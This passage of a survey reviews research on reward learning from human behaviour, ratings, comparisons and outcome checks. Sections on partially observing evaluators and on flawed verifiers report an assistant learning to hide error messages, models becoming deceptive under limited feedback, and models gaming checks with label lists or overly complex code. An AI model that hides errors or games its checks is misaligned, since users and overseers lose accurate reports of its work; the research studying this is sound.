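Rewards of 0 and 1.27 fit the person's behaviour and do no harm. Rewards of 19.14 and −20 fit it equally well, but with these a robot that plans using the person's real discount factor would value the detour at $19.14-0.95\times20=0.14$ and take the direct road.

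Such errors are likely in practice, since published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely. However, the theorem may overstate the danger. In the example, if the algorithm assumed a discount factor of 0.949, the reward for the second step would have to be below −140 to reverse the choice, and an algorithm that favours moderate rewards would not pick such a low value. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards can remove such cases, provided that the limits don't exclude the true reward.

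Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They do prove that for any assumed model and any dataset with continuous actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the algorithm gets badly wrong. But this person needs a peculiar bias towards precisely the actions in the dataset, such as an engine thrust of 0.7314 but not 0.7320. Hong and colleagues exclude such people by assuming strong log-concavity, and then prove that

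$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\big\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the parameters of the true and the inferred reward. The right-hand side measures how far the person's action probabilities $\pi^*$ differ from the model's $\tilde\pi$ in the situations the person visits, and $c$ measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the parameters move away from the best fit. Cutting the divergence between $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ to a quarter therefore halves the bound on the typical parameter error. Strong log-concavity roughly means that once someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate never makes them switch back. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where this natural-sounding condition fails.

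Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad. They trained a policy to imitate the combined play of ten people. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumes near-perfect flying would infer the wrong position. As the researchers blended more of this policy into the assumed model, the error in the inferred position shrank, and they saw no sign that a small error in the model could cause a large error in the inferred position.

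Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that nobody knows how often log-concavity holds. They also point out that two reward functions can have nearly the same parameters and still lead to opposite behaviour. These objections limit the theorem, but the two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including bizarre ones with values like 19.14 and −20. In Lunar Lander, only the position of the pad was unknown, which left no room for such distortions. Small modelling errors are therefore much less dangerous when designers know the form of the reward and only have to fill in a few numbers than when a neural network can assign any reward to any step.

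### Irrational behaviour can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the algorithm has the right model of the person's biases. In one of their grid worlds, one goal is worth 4 and another is worth either 0 or 1. A rational person detours around a hole to reach the larger goal in both cases, so the algorithm can't learn the smaller goal's value from their behaviour. A short-sighted person goes for the smaller goal only if it is worth 1, so the algorithm can infer its value from their choice.

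A driving simulation showed the same effect. A simulated driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four possible rewards, so the driver's behaviour provided only 0.004 units of information about the reward, out of a possible 1.39. A driver who planned three steps ahead overtook by leaving the road if the reward gave enough weight to speed, and merged otherwise. That driver's behaviour provided 0.70 units, about as much as narrowing the four possible rewards to two.

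Chan and colleagues also simulated eight departures from full rationality in 20 random environments, including optimism, an exaggerated sense of control and several kinds of short-sightedness. For seven of the eight, biased behaviour was more informative than rational behaviour when the bias was set to its best strength, but many other strengths made inference worse. The experiment therefore shows that biases can help inference, but it doesn't show whether people's actual biases do.

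The benefit also disappears if the model is wrong. When the algorithm treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. It often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody has a record of a real person's true reward. For the same reason, it is hard to check whether a model of a real person's biases is correct.

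### Do people compare outcomes or decisions?

Comparisons avoid the need to model how someone plans a whole task, but an algorithm still has to assume what people look for when they choose. When people compare short clips of behaviour, most algorithms assume that they favour the clip with the higher partial return, which is the total reward collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead favour the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose actions fall less short of the best available. For a clip $\sigma$,

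$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $V^*(s_t)$ is the expected return from acting optimally in situation $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected return from taking action $a_t$ and acting optimally afterwards.

In the three-cell corridor with a door worth 10, the robot earns a reward of 0 both in a clip where it steps from cell 1 to cell 2 and in a clip where it waits in cell 1. People who judge by partial return would therefore be indifferent between the clips. But the step has no regret, while waiting has a regret of 0.81, so people who judge by regret would prefer the step 69% of the time.

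If people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, it will infer a penalty of 0.81 for waiting in cell 1. This can be harmless in the same corridor, because a reward equal to negative regret is the true reward with potential shaping applied. In a new environment, the penalty may be wrong. Under the partial-return assumption, comparisons between clips of equal length also leave undetermined a constant added to the reward for every step, and this can do more harm. In a task where the true reward is -1 per step, the algorithm might infer +1 per step, and the robot would then avoid finishing. Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based comparisons don't have this problem. With unlimited data, they determine which policies are optimal, provided that people do judge by regret.

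Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk to find out how people actually judge, and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 if it hit a sheep, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

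The regret model predicted these comparisons better, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer the person gave, so neither model predicts individual answers well. More direct evidence is that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's position improved more, an improvement that partial return doesn't take into account.

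The regret model also needed less data. It led to a near-optimal policy more often with training sets of roughly 18 to 90 comparisons. Both models always led to one with about 180 or more. Knox and colleagues had collected extra clips to help the partial-return model, which makes the result more convincing. But the experiment used only one simple game, and the workers knew its rewards. Judging by regret requires people to recognise good decisions, which is harder in tasks where they lack expertise.

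The choice between regret and partial return matters less for language models. Knox and colleagues note that the two models make the same predictions if both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if nothing follows them. In a longer conversation, an answer can also put the user in a better or worse position for the next turn, and the two models' predictions can then differ.

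### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People can also misjudge an outcome because they don't see all of it. Users of ChatGPT, for example, can rate an answer without having seen the web pages on which the system based it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees observations $\vec o$, forms a belief $B(\vec s\mid\vec o)$ about the events $\vec s$ behind them, and compares outcomes by their expected return under that belief. If training assumes that the evaluator saw everything, it infers the apparent return

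$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\mathbb{E}_{\vec s\,'\sim B(\cdot\mid\vec o(\vec s))}\big[G(\vec s\,')\big]$$

instead of the true return $G(\vec s)$.

Their main example is an AI assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose leaving the computer untouched has a return of 0, a failed installation with a visible error has a return of −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error has a return of −6, because the user won't know what to fix. When the user sees a log without errors, they think there is a 90% chance that the computer is untouched and a 10% chance that the log hides a failure. The user therefore expects a return of −0.6 when a failure is hidden. With $\beta=1$, they prefer the hidden failure to the visible one 99% of the time, although they would prefer it only 27% of the time if they knew what had happened. Training on these preferences makes the assistant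 more likely to hide errors, and collecting more of them reinforces this.

Lang and colleagues prove that such training leads to at least one of two problems if the learned policy is worse than the best one and each course of events always produces the same observations. The main idea takes one equation. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its apparent average return. If $\bar E^+$ is the average amount by which evaluators overestimate the policy's outcomes and $\bar E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate them, then

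$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi).$$

Training maximises the policy's apparent return, so the learned policy looks at least as good as the best policy. If it is actually worse, people must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best policy. Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation, as when the assistant hides its errors. They call the second overjustification. Here the policy sacrifices true return to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail to show that all is well. Neither problem requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues also cite 2024 experiments in which language models became deceptive after training on feedback from evaluators with limited time or information.

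One remedy is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the model. This improved performance in Lang and colleagues' proof-of-concept experiments, but it requires knowing what the evaluator believes, and even then the return may remain ambiguous. In the software example, raising the value of an untouched computer by 1 and lowering the value of a hidden failure by 9 leaves the expected value of a clean log unchanged, since $0.9\times1-0.1\times9=0$, so no comparison based on the log can reveal the change. Asking the same user for a rating wouldn't help, because the rating would depend on the same log, but a program that tests whether the software runs would catch the hidden failure.

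### Labels that depend on the learner

An algorithm that uses people's labels as rewards assumes that the same action always gets the same label. This assumption can be false even when people see everything. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested it with human trainers and found that whether a trainer gave positive or negative feedback on a decision depended on the learner's current policy.

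In experiments that Jeon and colleagues cite, people judged a learner relative to their expectations, which are likely to rise as the learner improves. If a trainer praises a run early in training and criticises the same run later, an algorithm that treats both labels as measurements of a fixed reward would average them, and the average would depend on how much of the feedback came early. A robot could lose a skill if the trainer stops praising what they have come to expect.

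MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm called COACH, which treats feedback as a judgment of an action relative to the learner's current behaviour. COACH makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, without first inferring a fixed reward function. They used it to teach a physical robot several behaviours, even though the robot's camera data was noisy. But this feedback goes out of date as the learner improves, so trainers have to keep providing it, and their stored labels cannot simply serve as the reward for training another system.

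## Do ratings or comparisons train better reward models for language?

Most developers train language reward models on comparisons, although annotators could rate each answer instead. It is hard to tell which works better because ratings and comparisons usually come from different datasets. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one small reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. They tested both on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers to a prompt the higher reward, so guessing scores 50%. The model trained on ratings scored 55.8% and the model trained on comparisons 64.2%. But the ratings covered 20,000 answers from one dataset, and the 40,000 comparisons came from another, with different prompts, answers and annotators. With two larger datasets, the gap grew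 from 8 points to 18, so much of it may not be caused by the format.

Converting ratings into comparisons keeps the prompts and answers the same. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) does this with scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses, pairing only hypotheses that the same scientist rated. But two hypotheses with the same rating give no comparison, even if the scientist preferred one. A fair test needs people to both rate and compare the same answers.

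### The same answers, rated and compared

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran the first test of this kind with human labels. They used HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two answers each. Annotators saw both answers and rated each on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie. Three to five annotators judged most pairs.

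Wang and colleagues coded the choices from −3 to 3 and averaged the three most similar for each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even these three spanned more than two points, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.878 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Much of this increase is automatic, because the procedure discards conflicting answers.

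They then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model with 70 billion parameters. For ratings they used squared error. For comparisons they tried three losses, where $\Delta$ is the predicted reward of the winner minus that of the loser, and $m$ is the stated strength of the preference, from 1 to 3:

$$L_{\text{plain}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

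Suppose an annotator rates one answer much better than another ($m=3$) and the model scores it 1 point higher. The plain loss is 0.31, the margin loss 2.13 and the scaled loss 0.94. The margin loss is large because the predicted gap is less than 3, even though the order is right. The scaled loss counts the judgment as three identical comparisons, so it penalises mistakes on clear cases heavily. If the model instead scores the much better answer 3 points lower, the scaled loss is 9.15 and the margin loss 6.00.

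| Training data and loss | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, all five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Ratings, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Comparisons, plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Comparisons, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Comparisons, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
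| Comparisons, scaled, starting from the helpfulness model | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from these RewardBench scores that the format matters little if training uses all the information in the annotations. The best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0, and the best trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so scores vary by about half a point by chance, and this difference is too small to mean anything. They also used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, which makes small gaps even less reliable.

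However, the best comparison model used the strength of each preference as well as the order, and calling one answer "much better" is a kind of rating. The plain model, which used only the order, scored 1.5 points below the helpfulness model. It did worse on hard chat and safety but better on reasoning, perhaps because reasoning tasks pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, so the order contains nearly all the useful information.

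Cleaning the data mattered about as much as the choice of format. When Wang and colleagues kept the pairs with widely differing judgments, the score of one of their models fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also used every annotation instead of the three most similar, it fell to 92.3. The amount of training data also differed between formats. The ratings models trained on two passes through HelpSteer2, while the comparison models trained on one pass through the filtered pairs because further passes led to overfitting.

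### Do comparisons add anything to ratings?

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that comparisons add information that ratings miss. Their reward model scored 93.0 when trained on helpfulness ratings alone, and 93.7 when then trained on annotators' comparisons. When the second stage used comparisons converted from the ratings instead, the score was 92.9, so repeating the same information in another format didn't help. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still had a consistent preference for one answer. But a second round of ratings might also have helped by averaging out noise, and Wang and colleagues did not test that.

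The order of training also matters. Training on comparisons first and ratings second gave only 92.2, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the scale of the rewards. Helpfulness ratings run from 0 to 4, but the rewards of their best comparison-trained model ran from −33.5 to 2.7, so training such a model to predict ratings begins with enormous errors. Comparisons also don't set a zero point for rewards. An answer with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the better one in its pair as the worse one. A developer who wants to keep only good answers for further training can therefore set a threshold on predicted ratings but not on comparison-trained rewards.

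Zhang and colleagues found a larger benefit from combining the formats. They trained one network with two outputs, one fitted to comparisons and the other to ratings. With the smaller datasets, the comparison output scored 71.0 on RewardBench, against 64.2 for a model trained on comparisons alone. The ratings output scored 65.4, against 55.8 for a model trained on ratings alone. But the joint network was trained on both datasets, so the benefit may come from more varied data rather than from combining the formats.

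### Why ratings and comparisons can disagree

In HelpSteer2, the difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlates at 0.90 with the stated preference. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found far less agreement. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons, with ties allowed, for answers by Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot model. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers rated answers and thirteen others compared them, and the researchers combined three workers' judgments in each format. They also had the language model GPT-3.5 do both tasks.

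| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5, though ties account for most of this. Even so, agreement was low. People's ratings and comparisons matched on 41% of pairs, compared with the 33% expected if they had been unrelated but had the same shares of wins and ties.

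Much of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons is probably ordinary noise. Bansal and colleagues found that one worker's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a tie on only one side as half an agreement. By the same rule, people's ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time, so changing the format caused about as much disagreement as changing the person. Combined judgments should be less noisy than one worker's, though, so the format probably has some effect of its own.

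This is compatible with the correlation of 0.90, partly because a correlation depends mostly on the large gaps, while a count of matching results weights every pair equally, including near-ties. Suppose four pairs of answers have rating differences of −3, 0, 0 and 3, and preferences of −3, −1, 1 and 3. The correlation is 0.95, yet the formats give the same winner for only two pairs. Near-ties were probably common in Bansal and colleagues' data, because all the answers came from the same model.

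The procedures also differed. In HelpSteer2, the same annotators rated and compared the answers in one sitting, with both in view, and Wang and colleagues then removed outlying judgments. Someone who has just given two answers a 4 and a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. Seeing both answers may also change the ratings themselves. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of two answers side by side, and these disagreed with ratings of single answers on 58% of 500 pairs. Raters gave scores in both cases, but in one they could see a second answer.

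HelpSteer2's design is therefore good for testing which loss makes better use of a set of judgments. It cannot show how well people would rate answers they saw one at a time, or how well they would compare answers they had not already rated.

### The winner depends on how people judge the result

Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models on GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons of the same answers. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. People then judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 553 new prompts.

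When people judged by comparing, Alpaca's unselected answers won 33.9% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Selection by the ratings model raised this to 39.2%, and selection by the comparison model to 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 5.0 points for the ratings model and 4.3 for the comparison model. Bansal and colleagues describe this as each format favouring models trained on it, but the ratings model's 0.7-point lead on 553 prompts is well within chance. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that comparison-trained models have an advantage when people judge by comparing and little or none when they judge by rating.

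The effect also appeared when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons before training, so the loss function does not explain it. Perhaps people pay attention to different qualities when they compare two answers, and a reward model learns to favour those qualities.

A similar pattern appears in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, though they don't point it out. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation, once on annotators' comparisons and once on comparisons converted from ratings. On two tests in which a version of GPT-4 compares answers, the model trained on annotators' comparisons scored clearly higher, with 40.4 against 32.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 52.8 against 47.7 on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, in which a version of GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, the scores were almost equal, at 8.66 and 8.61. The tests also use different prompts, so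 the judging format may not be the cause.

Neither ratings nor comparisons provide a neutral test. Someone choosing between two chatbots compares their answers, but someone who already uses one usually sees a single answer at a time. A test based on comparisons can therefore overstate how much existing users would gain from comparison-based training.

### Single labels without pairs

Annotators can also simply mark an answer as good or bad, much as chatbot users do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced a way to train on such labels in *KTO* (2024), named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Like direct preference optimisation, KTO needs no separate reward model. It takes the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ to be

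$$\rho(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which measures how much more likely the answer is under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, than under the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Apart from weights for the two kinds of label, training then maximises

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(x,y)-z_0]\big) & \text{if the label is good,}\\[2pt] \sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0-\rho(x,y)]\big) & \text{if the label is bad.}\end{cases}$$

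The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the average of $\rho$ over the model's own answers. A good answer should end up above this average and a bad one below it, so the average replaces the rival answer in a comparison. Since $\sigma$ is nearly flat far from zero, answers with rewards far from the average have little influence. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but the model may fail to learn from correct labels that are hard to fit.

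Ethayarajh and colleagues made their labels from comparison datasets by marking each winner as good and each loser as bad. With models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation. It also worked well when they kept only one answer per prompt. This is a fair test of the two training methods, because the prompts, answers and annotators were the same. But it gives little evidence of how well people judge single answers, because the annotators only compared answers, and an excellent answer that lost to a slightly better one was labelled bad.

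*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests adding single labels to comparisons. Its reward model assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 9 and uses the average score as the reward. Labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" train it to concentrate the probability on 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, which supplies the fixed scale that comparisons lack. On a role-play test, adding these labels raised the overall score from 68.1 to 70.2. But three of the test's four measures use the same categories as the labels, checking whether the top answer is good, whether it is at least not bad, and whether the bottom answer is bad. On the fourth measure, accuracy on pairs, the gain was smaller, from 74.4 to 75.8.

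Label quality also seems to matter. For general prompts, an AI system supplied the labels and people made simple corrections. Adding these labels raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points on a test with checkable answers but lowered it on RewardBench for all four model sizes, by up to 2.4 points.

### Newer tests

Scores above 90 on RewardBench are now mainly of historical interest, since leading models score at least 20 points lower on the newer *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), where a reward model usually has to pick one correct answer out of four. The test also includes questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, rewards should differ less among correct answers than between correct and incorrect ones. Ratings might help, since a rater can give "red" and "green" the same score, whereas HelpSteer2's annotators had to choose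 one response over the other. But Malik and colleagues trained only Bradley-Terry models, so their experiments can't show whether ratings help.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* likewise tests different ways of using comparisons but includes no model trained on ratings. With an 8-billion-parameter model and HelpSteer2's comparisons, plain Bradley-Terry training led to 433 errors on RewardBench, while learning cutpoints between the categories of preference strength led to 282. This supports Wang and colleagues' finding that preference strength is worth recording. The average size of the errors also fell, from 3.83 to 0.50, but that is weaker evidence because the two models' rewards may not be on the same scale.

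The best way to use preference strength is less certain. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but with the 8-billion-parameter model and the same dataset, it scored 75.7 on RewardBench, compared with 80.2 for the margin loss. Across three base models and two datasets, learned cutpoints gave the highest RewardBench average in three of the six combinations, the scaled loss in two, and a method that turns strengths into preset probabilities in one. These differences are larger than the 0.3-point gap between Wang and colleagues' best ratings-only and comparison-only models, so the choice of loss can easily determine which format scores higher.

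Language models now often replace human annotators, and ratings may suit them better than comparisons. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took lower-quality answers and added irrelevant features that an AI judge tends to like. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when it compared answers, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. Developers who use AI feedback therefore cannot assume that the format that suits people also suits an AI judge.

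A small difference in benchmark scores may not affect the final language model much. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 answers, and the results correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. They also used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, where those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good language models, provided that the reward model shared a base model and a source of training prompts with the model being trained. When the base models differed, even reward models with top scores often failed to improve the language model.

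## Can expert demonstrations replace outcome checks in training language models to reason?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses automatic outcome checks, mostly in mathematics and programming. The language model writes several answers to the same question, with its reasoning before each one. A program then compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs the code against unit tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The most common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), measures each reward against the rest of its group:

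$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s} .$$

$r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token of a positively scored answer, including its reasoning, more likely, and every token of a negatively scored one less likely. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

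An outcome check ignores the reasoning, so training reinforces whatever reasoning leads to correct answers, including backtracking that comparisons with expert demonstrations may penalise. This matters most for questions that are hard to answer in one step. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained models to multiply four-digit numbers. A model trained to imitate the correct products without reasoning got 0.5% of new problems right, while one trained with RLVR got 93.8%.

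DeepSeek-R1 made training with outcome checks popular in 2025. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now use the method. Developers are also extending it to medicine, science and writing, where another language model often has to check the output.

### Checks that make mistakes

A check can fail correct work (a false negative) or pass wrong work (a false positive). Programs that compare answers with a key mostly produce false negatives. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on a strong model's answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but on average only 86% of correct answers passed. Hand-written rules can miss, for example, that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are equal. The share of correct answers that passed fell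 to 78% on a harder dataset and was also lower for stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match.

Unit tests are more prone to false positives, because they cover only the cases that someone thought of. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which an automated attacker found incorrect fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Language models acting as judges also tend to accept wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of correct ones.

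If a check passes wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and fails correct ones with probability $\rho^-$, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds the average for a wrong one by

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^- .$$

This gap is 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the judge. When errors are random, a smaller gap mostly slows learning. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 test when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Other models are less tolerant, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped.

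Errors in a check do far more damage when a model can learn to trigger them. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, researchers planted a flaw that made the check reward the keyword "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Models also find flaws that nobody planted. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to state a rule that sorts trains, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The check tested only whether the output gave each train the right label, so a plain list of labels also passed. Models trained with RLVR, such as GPT-5, often produced such lists, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had no RLVR training, did not. These models differ in many other ways, but a training experiment also points to RLVR as the cause. Reward and true performance diverged after about 250 steps of training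 with the flawed check, but not with a stricter check that rejected such lists.

A model can learn to exploit a check from repeated rewards alone, without seeing the check's code, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out. In the experiments behind *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model checking part of its work. Adding a check on style stopped this.

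A more accurate judge is not necessarily harder to fool. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck answers that had failed a rule-based check, which raised the trained model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3%. When they trained the judge on labelled examples, it became better at classifying a fixed set of answers. But the model being trained learned to produce patterns that the judge mistook for correct answers, and that model's accuracy peaked at 55.6%. Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers can't show how it will respond to answers from a model trained on its judgements.

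### Learning a reward from expert answers

Many tasks have no reliable check but plenty of expert answers. These answers seldom include the reasoning behind them, so a model that imitates them doesn't learn to reason. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, instead use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function $r$ from the expert answers. If training also penalises moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with strength $\beta$, the best policy gives answer $a$ to question $q$ with probability

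$$\pi^*(a\mid q)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)\,e^{r(a,q)/\beta}.$$

To make the expert answers as likely as possible under this formula, each update moves the parameters of the reward function in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla r\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla r\big].$$

This raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the model's own. Ziebart and colleagues' method compares drivers' routes with predicted routes in the same way, but sums over every possible route. Here, a sample of the model's current answers replaces that sum.

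Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, trains one language model in two competing roles, a policy that answers questions and a critic that tries to identify the expert's answers. The critic reasons about the policy's answer and the expert's answer to the same question, then picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. On mathematics tasks, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0.55 for a tie. The policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. GRPO then updates the model in both roles, and the process repeats.

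The tie option keeps the contest stable, because the critic can only guess when the two answers are equally good, and random guesses would give the policy a noisy reward. Since a tie earns the critic a reward of 0.55, it does best to declare one whenever it is less than 55% sure. Cai and colleagues also found that the policy cycled through old tricks that the critic no longer detected, so they take half of the critic's training pairs from a store of past answers. Without this store, the smallest model's accuracy on one mathematics task fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with imitation.

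They tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. DeepMath contains about 103,000 varied mathematics problems. The last column of the table shows what share of the gap between imitation and the outcome check RARO closed.

| Accuracy (%) | Untrained | Imitation | RARO | Outcome check | Gap closed |
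|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 | 81% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 | 37% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 | 64% |

RARO almost matched the outcome check on Countdown, where a critic can verify an answer with a little arithmetic, but it needed more training steps to reach similar accuracy. It was about 7 to 10 points behind the outcome check on DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem.

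The model learned to reason. On Countdown, it tried combinations one after another and rejected those that didn't work. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% to 61.3% as the limit on its reasoning grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens, while the imitating model stayed at 40.7%.

However, the DeepMath results provide little evidence about tasks without an answer key, because the expert demonstrations in these experiments are just the final answers that the outcome check uses. If the policy's answer matches the expert's, the critic cannot tell them apart and should declare a tie. If the policy's answer is wrong, the critic can win by spotting the mistake. The contest therefore rewards nearly the same thing as an answer match. Imitating bare answers is also a weak baseline, since it teaches the model to skip its reasoning. The dataset includes worked solutions, but Cai and colleagues did not use them in any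 training run.

Poetry is a better test of a task whose outcomes can't be checked. Cai and colleagues used about 40,000 published poems as demonstrations, with prompts written by GPT-5. GPT-5 preferred the 7B model's poem to the published one 25.0% of the time after training with RARO, compared with 5.9% after imitation. This is a large improvement, but it depends on the preferences of one AI judge, and the scores fluctuated during training.

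### Rewards for each step

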